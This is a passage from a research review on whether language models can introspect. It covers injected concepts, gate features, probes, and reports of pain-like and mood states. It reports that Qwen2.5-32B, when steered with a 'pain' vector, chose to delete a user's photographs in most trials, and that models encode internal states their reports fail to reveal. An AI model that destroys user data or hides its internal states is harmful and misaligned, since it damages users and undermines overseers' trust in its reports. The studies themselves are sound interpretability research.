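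Singh and colleagues also argue that behavior alone can't establish introspection in the strong sense. All of a model's answers depend on its hidden states, even when it judges whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They want evidence of a separate process whose subject is the model's own computation.

### How the report comes about

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that produce the report. Lindsey was one of the authors. In their main setup, Gemma detected about 39% of injections and had no false alarms. They describe a process with three steps:

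1. The injected vector activates a large number of features in the layers right after the injection. Some respond to a particular concept and others to many different ones. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers, which normally push the model to answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

Resetting 200 gate features to their normal activity during an injection lowered Gemma's detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection made Gemma falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence-carrier features roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

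Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it finish the sentence, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing an injected concept and naming it are largely separate.

The gates also help explain why models miss so many injections but raise so few false alarms. Models answer "no" by default, and this default comes from the later stages of training. Gemma's base version, which had learned only to predict text, reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in about the same share of trials with a real injection. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimization.

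Small changes can make a model report injected concepts much more often. Removing the direction Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector at one layer raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from its training, without any false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) similarly taught a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to report brief injections of concepts that were not used in training. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that there was nothing to report.

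### Where was it?

The features that Macar and colleagues changed, like the Texas feature in the Dallas experiment, belong to a possibly inexact imitation of the model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by working directly with attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention steps, in three smaller models.

The researchers also change the question by asking the model where, if anywhere, they injected a concept. The prompt contains ten labeled words, and they inject the concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the affected word's label or "none". Only its first output token counts, so it can't draw on anything it has already written.

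Two groups of heads did most of the work. The researchers found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The last two columns of the table show how often the model then named each word:

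| Model | Right position | Right "none" | Gate heads' word | Router heads' word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. Llama also raised many false alarms, particularly when the labels were in random order.

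Still, this is some of the best evidence against causal bypassing. A vector for "bread" doesn't favor the answer "6", and a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help a model choose among ten positions. Random vectors of the same length left the models below chance, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain their success.

Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state. Singh and colleagues would require more. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means, and a report can be true of a hidden state under either definition. But a report like "something changed at word 6" gives only a very small part of a full description of the hidden state.

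### Reports of learned preferences

Injections are artificial, so researchers also want to test reports about what a model has learned by itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for invented characters. One character might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for price, noise and three other attributes. The training examples contained only the choices. The researchers then asked the models to state the weights.

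A 32-billion-parameter model learned to make choices that matched the intended weights before it learned to report the weights it followed. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its stated weights and those it actually followed was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer chose about as well but didn't learn to report their weights accurately under the same training.

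Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each trained component contributed to making choices and to reporting the weights. If the report is grounded, the same components should matter for both. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't.

This measure could become a way to check a report without knowing the right answer. But all 32 accurate models started from the 3,000-step version and all 32 inaccurate ones from the 1,000-step version, so the measure might be detecting some other difference between those versions.

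### Models that always give the same answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result from eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered hidden states, attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Ferrara also ran controls in which nothing was altered.

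Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, using the models' answers to tell the two apart gave an AUC of 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. A result close to chance can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so Ferrara also ran an equivalence test, which estimates the largest effect consistent with the data. It put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

The hidden states did contain the information. Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes for two models, and a probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs 95.8% of the time in one and 75.0% in the other. A model trained to report such changes was right in all 200 test trials.

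The tight bound applies only to the answers the models gave, not to what they could have reported under other conditions. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, so its answers couldn't have carried any information. But it stated lower confidence in altered runs, and this confidence distinguished them from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647, as one would expect if a strong default answer hid a weak signal.

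Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on this kind of change. But Zou and colleagues' models located injections far more often than chance and were no larger, so model size alone can't explain the different results. The difference may come from the vectors, which Zou and colleagues selected for being easy to detect, or from the ten-way question, which makes a fixed "no" less likely.

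### Unreported pain

Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) applies the same approach to pain, which might matter more. Other researchers had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added this direction to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. They could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

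For a text-only baseline, the models read their own altered output with the vector removed and answered the same question. The smaller models never named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model version, question wording and vector strength, each tested in 120 trials. In the remaining combination, Llama named it 4 times, compared with 3 times from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector active while the models answered made little difference. At about the strength used in the original research, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

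A probe at the point where the report begins could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The vector also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and 16% to 29% with the sadness vector. The model therefore encoded and used the state but didn't report it.

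However, "pain" may not be the best name for the state. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain vector produced words like "guilty" and "worthless" in nearly every completion at the higher strengths. None of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. A model could reasonably avoid the label "pain", but that wouldn't justify answering "nothing", as Qwen2.5-32B did every time without additional training.

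Trained denials of feelings don't seem to be the main cause. Ferrara also tested Qwen models with an adapter that stops them from habitually replying that an AI has no feelings. With the adapter, the 7-billion-parameter version tended to report a non-emotional push even when nothing had changed.

Ferrara also trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to report the state correctly on every new task. This shows that the information was available to them, but the training didn't give them a general ability to report their states. When Ferrara tested them on states they hadn't been trained to report, they mostly reported nothing or named a similar state from their training.

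### Ratings from 0 to 9

If yes-or-no answers hide a weak signal, a numerical rating might reveal it. Martorell and Bianchi tested this on eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During ten-turn conversations, they asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They then compared the ratings with the outputs of probes for the same four states.

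The ratings did respond to the hidden states. Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average rating differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between steering down and steering up, depending on the state.

But the ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the combinations with a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading of the previous reply explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for its reading at the token where the model begins its answer. Asking a question shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, even when the question was about the length of the last reply.

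Some of the closer match after the question may be circular, because the model computes its rating at that same token and the probe could partly be detecting the number the model is about to give.

The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations, when about 8 would be expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B's happiness rating had a standardized association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user, almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant".

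Larger models separated their own ratings from the user's somewhat better, but their ratings didn't follow the state before the question any more closely or become more specific to the state they were asked about. The probes may measure the mood expressed in a model's text rather than a separate internal state. Even if they do, a happiness rating that barely reflects the mood of the model's last reply is not a useful measurement.

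### Thoughts reported as sights

Models that also take images can make another kind of mistake, naming an injected concept correctly but reporting it as something in the picture. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six such models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. On each trial, a model had to say what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was about.

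Only Gemma-3-27B did well. When shown a plain gray image, it detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials, and it had 3 false alarms in 972. Under the same injection and scoring, it gave the concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. So the injection's direct effect on the output doesn't seem to explain most of the correct names, although the two questions may differ in how strongly they suggest other answers.

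Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61.3% of trials but named the right concept in only 3.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap between detecting an injection and identifying the concept in much larger models.

Gemma's score fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object. Stronger injections also made it more likely to report the injected concept as visible. It never did this when the added vector was 10% as long as the hidden state, but it did in 22.7% of trials at 20% and 51% at 40%.

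The opposite mistake also occurred. With a differently worded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures of objects, although nobody had injected one. The thoughts it reported were associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked models for ordinary captions of real photographs, without mentioning injected thoughts. Injected objects appeared in up to 87% of the captions. In one case, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. The mention of pizzas reflected its hidden states, but a reader would have taken it as a description of the picture.
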